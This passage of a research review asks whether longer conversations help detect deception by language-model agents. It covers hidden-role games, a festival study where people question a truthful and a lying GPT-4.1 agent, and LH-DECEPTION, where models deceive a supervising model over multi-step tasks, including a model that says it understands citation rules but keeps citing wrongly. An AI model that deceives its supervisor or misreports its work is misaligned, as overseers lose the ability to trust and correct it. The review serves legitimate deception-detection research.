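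| Player who speaks last | Town's win rate |
|---|---|
| Mafioso | 58.6% |
| Villager | 63.6% |
| Detective | 71.7% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 13 points. The published advantages understate the effect of speaking last because each role's overall rate includes the games in which it spoke last. The mafioso's rate was about 9 points higher when it spoke last than when another player did, and the detective's was about 11 points higher.

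A villager that weighed the evidence perfectly would not need to hear the truth last. But part of the effect may be reasonable, because the last speaker can answer everyone and nobody can reply. A mafioso that speaks after the detective can invent an explanation that the detective has no chance to correct. Another round would let the detective respond, but one player would still speak last.

The order effect can bias any comparison of short and long discussions. If longer debates happen to end with honest players more often, detection will seem to improve with length. Costa and Vicente also point out that two rounds are too few for players to revise their beliefs repeatedly, as they would in full Mafia.

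### Asking more questions

In most hidden-role games, an observer has to share speaking time with everyone else. A person who can question a suspect directly might make better use of a longer conversation. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RogueAI* with visitors to a science festival. Players questioned two GPT-4.1 agents in Italian about a fictional incident, such as the misuse of an email account. One agent was told to answer truthfully, and the other was allowed to lie. A player could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

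In Candussio and colleagues' study, players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6%. Those who asked all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Accuracy was highest among players who asked six, but only 36 sessions fell into that group. Players decided when to stop, which could hide a benefit from longer questioning. Those who spotted the liar quickly might have stopped early, while those with harder cases might have used every question. Ruling this out would require assigning the number of questions at random.

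Players' choice of questions didn't help much either. About two thirds put nearly the same questions to both agents, which let them compare the two directly, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Players who asked about specific facts, such as access logs or times, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the others. Those who accused an agent directly were right in 50.6% of sessions, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gave the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. But the difference is close to what chance could produce, and players who were already confused may have been more likely to accuse.

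The answers contained useful clues. The deceptive agent hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and used three times as many question marks, often turning the question back on the player. A simple statistical classifier using four such features identified the liar in 75.6% of sessions. Its advantage over the players is partly unfair, because it learned from hundreds of labelled sessions with the same model and the same three stories. But its accuracy suggests that many players failed because they didn't know which features to look for, and that more answers of the same kind would not have helped with that.

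These judges were people, so the result doesn't show how a model would perform as the questioner. The available evidence on models doesn't show that longer dialogue helps. In Markowitz and Levine's experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better on interviews of over two minutes than on short interrogations, though the two sets of recordings also differed in other ways.

### When longer conversations contain more deception

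A longer conversation also gives a speaker more chances to deceive, and one false claim may need others to support it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LH-DECEPTION*, where one model performs 14 connected business-consulting tasks for a second model acting as its supervisor. Each task allows up to three attempts, and the program introduces pressures such as missing data or an investor's deadline. A third model then reads the history and marks which responses were deceptive.

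Across 11 models, the share of responses marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324. Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", in which a model departs slightly from its instructions and eventually makes things up. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the source of its citations, and the model said it had understood the requirement but kept citing incorrectly.

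The study also compared two ways of auditing the same work. An auditor that could see the history up to the step immediately after each pressure event found 7.1% more deceptive responses than one that saw only that step. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases involved omissions or misstatements several turns after the event.

This supports the idea that some deception is visible only in context. A false claim about earlier work looks ordinary to a reader who hasn't seen that work. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the additional flags were correct. An auditor with more to read might find more contradictions, or might become more willing to accuse, as WOLF's observers might have. The increase in flags is also modest, given how much more the auditor could see.

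The supervisor's trust is closer to a player's judgment in a hidden-role game, because the supervisor judges its partner while the work is under way. Models that the auditor more often marked as deceptive earned lower trust on average. DeepSeek V3-0324's average trust score was below −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that a model can tell which partners to distrust during a long exchange. However, Xu and colleagues told the supervisor what to look for, such as outside data passed off as the company's own. Poor work could also lower the supervisor's trust even if the performer was honest. The comparison uses trust scores averaged over all 14 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the supervisor's judgment improved from one task to the next.

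Deception also seems more common in longer exchanges than in short tests. GPT-4o's deception rate was 64% in these tasks and 29% on DeceptionBench, which uses single prompts. The tests also differ in their tasks, pressures and scoring, so length can't explain the whole gap. If deception becomes more common as a conversation continues, an observer's precision will rise even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. A study would then need to report recall and the false positive rate at each stage to show that detection had improved.

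### Does length itself impair a model's judgment?

A longer transcript could also make a model worse at detecting lies, because it contains more irrelevant or misleading text. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested a related effect in three small models, using 999 yes-or-no factual questions. The models answered each question either on its own or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns, and could also answer "I don't know".

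The earlier turns were of four kinds: confirmations with no real content, talk about related topics, talk that used invented terms, and talk that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The effect of length depended on the model and the kind of talk.

| Model | Longer conversation of routine confirmations | Longer conversation of misleading talk |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | More accurate, more "I don't know" answers | Slightly more accurate, more "I don't know" answers |
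| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | More accurate, fewer "I don't know" answers | No clear change in accuracy, more "I don't know" answers |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | More accurate, more "I don't know" answers | Less accurate, fewer "I don't know" answers |

Accuracy here means correct answers relative to wrong ones. All three models improved when the extra turns were empty, so length alone did not make them worse. Qwen2.5 gave the most correct answers when it was shown a question alone (72%), but it was the only model whose accuracy fell steadily as misleading dialogue got longer. It also became less likely to answer "I don't know".

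Neergaard and colleagues tested small models on factual recall and did not ask them to judge whether anyone was lying. Werewolf is also harder in one respect, because a player can't recall the answer from its own knowledge. But the misleading turns in the study resemble what Werewolves add to a debate. Models that respond to such turns as Qwen2.5 did would become more confident and less accurate the longer the Werewolves talked, while models like Phi-4-mini would more often decline to name anyone. A longer debate could therefore help or harm the villagers depending on which model plays them, even if the words they heard were the same.
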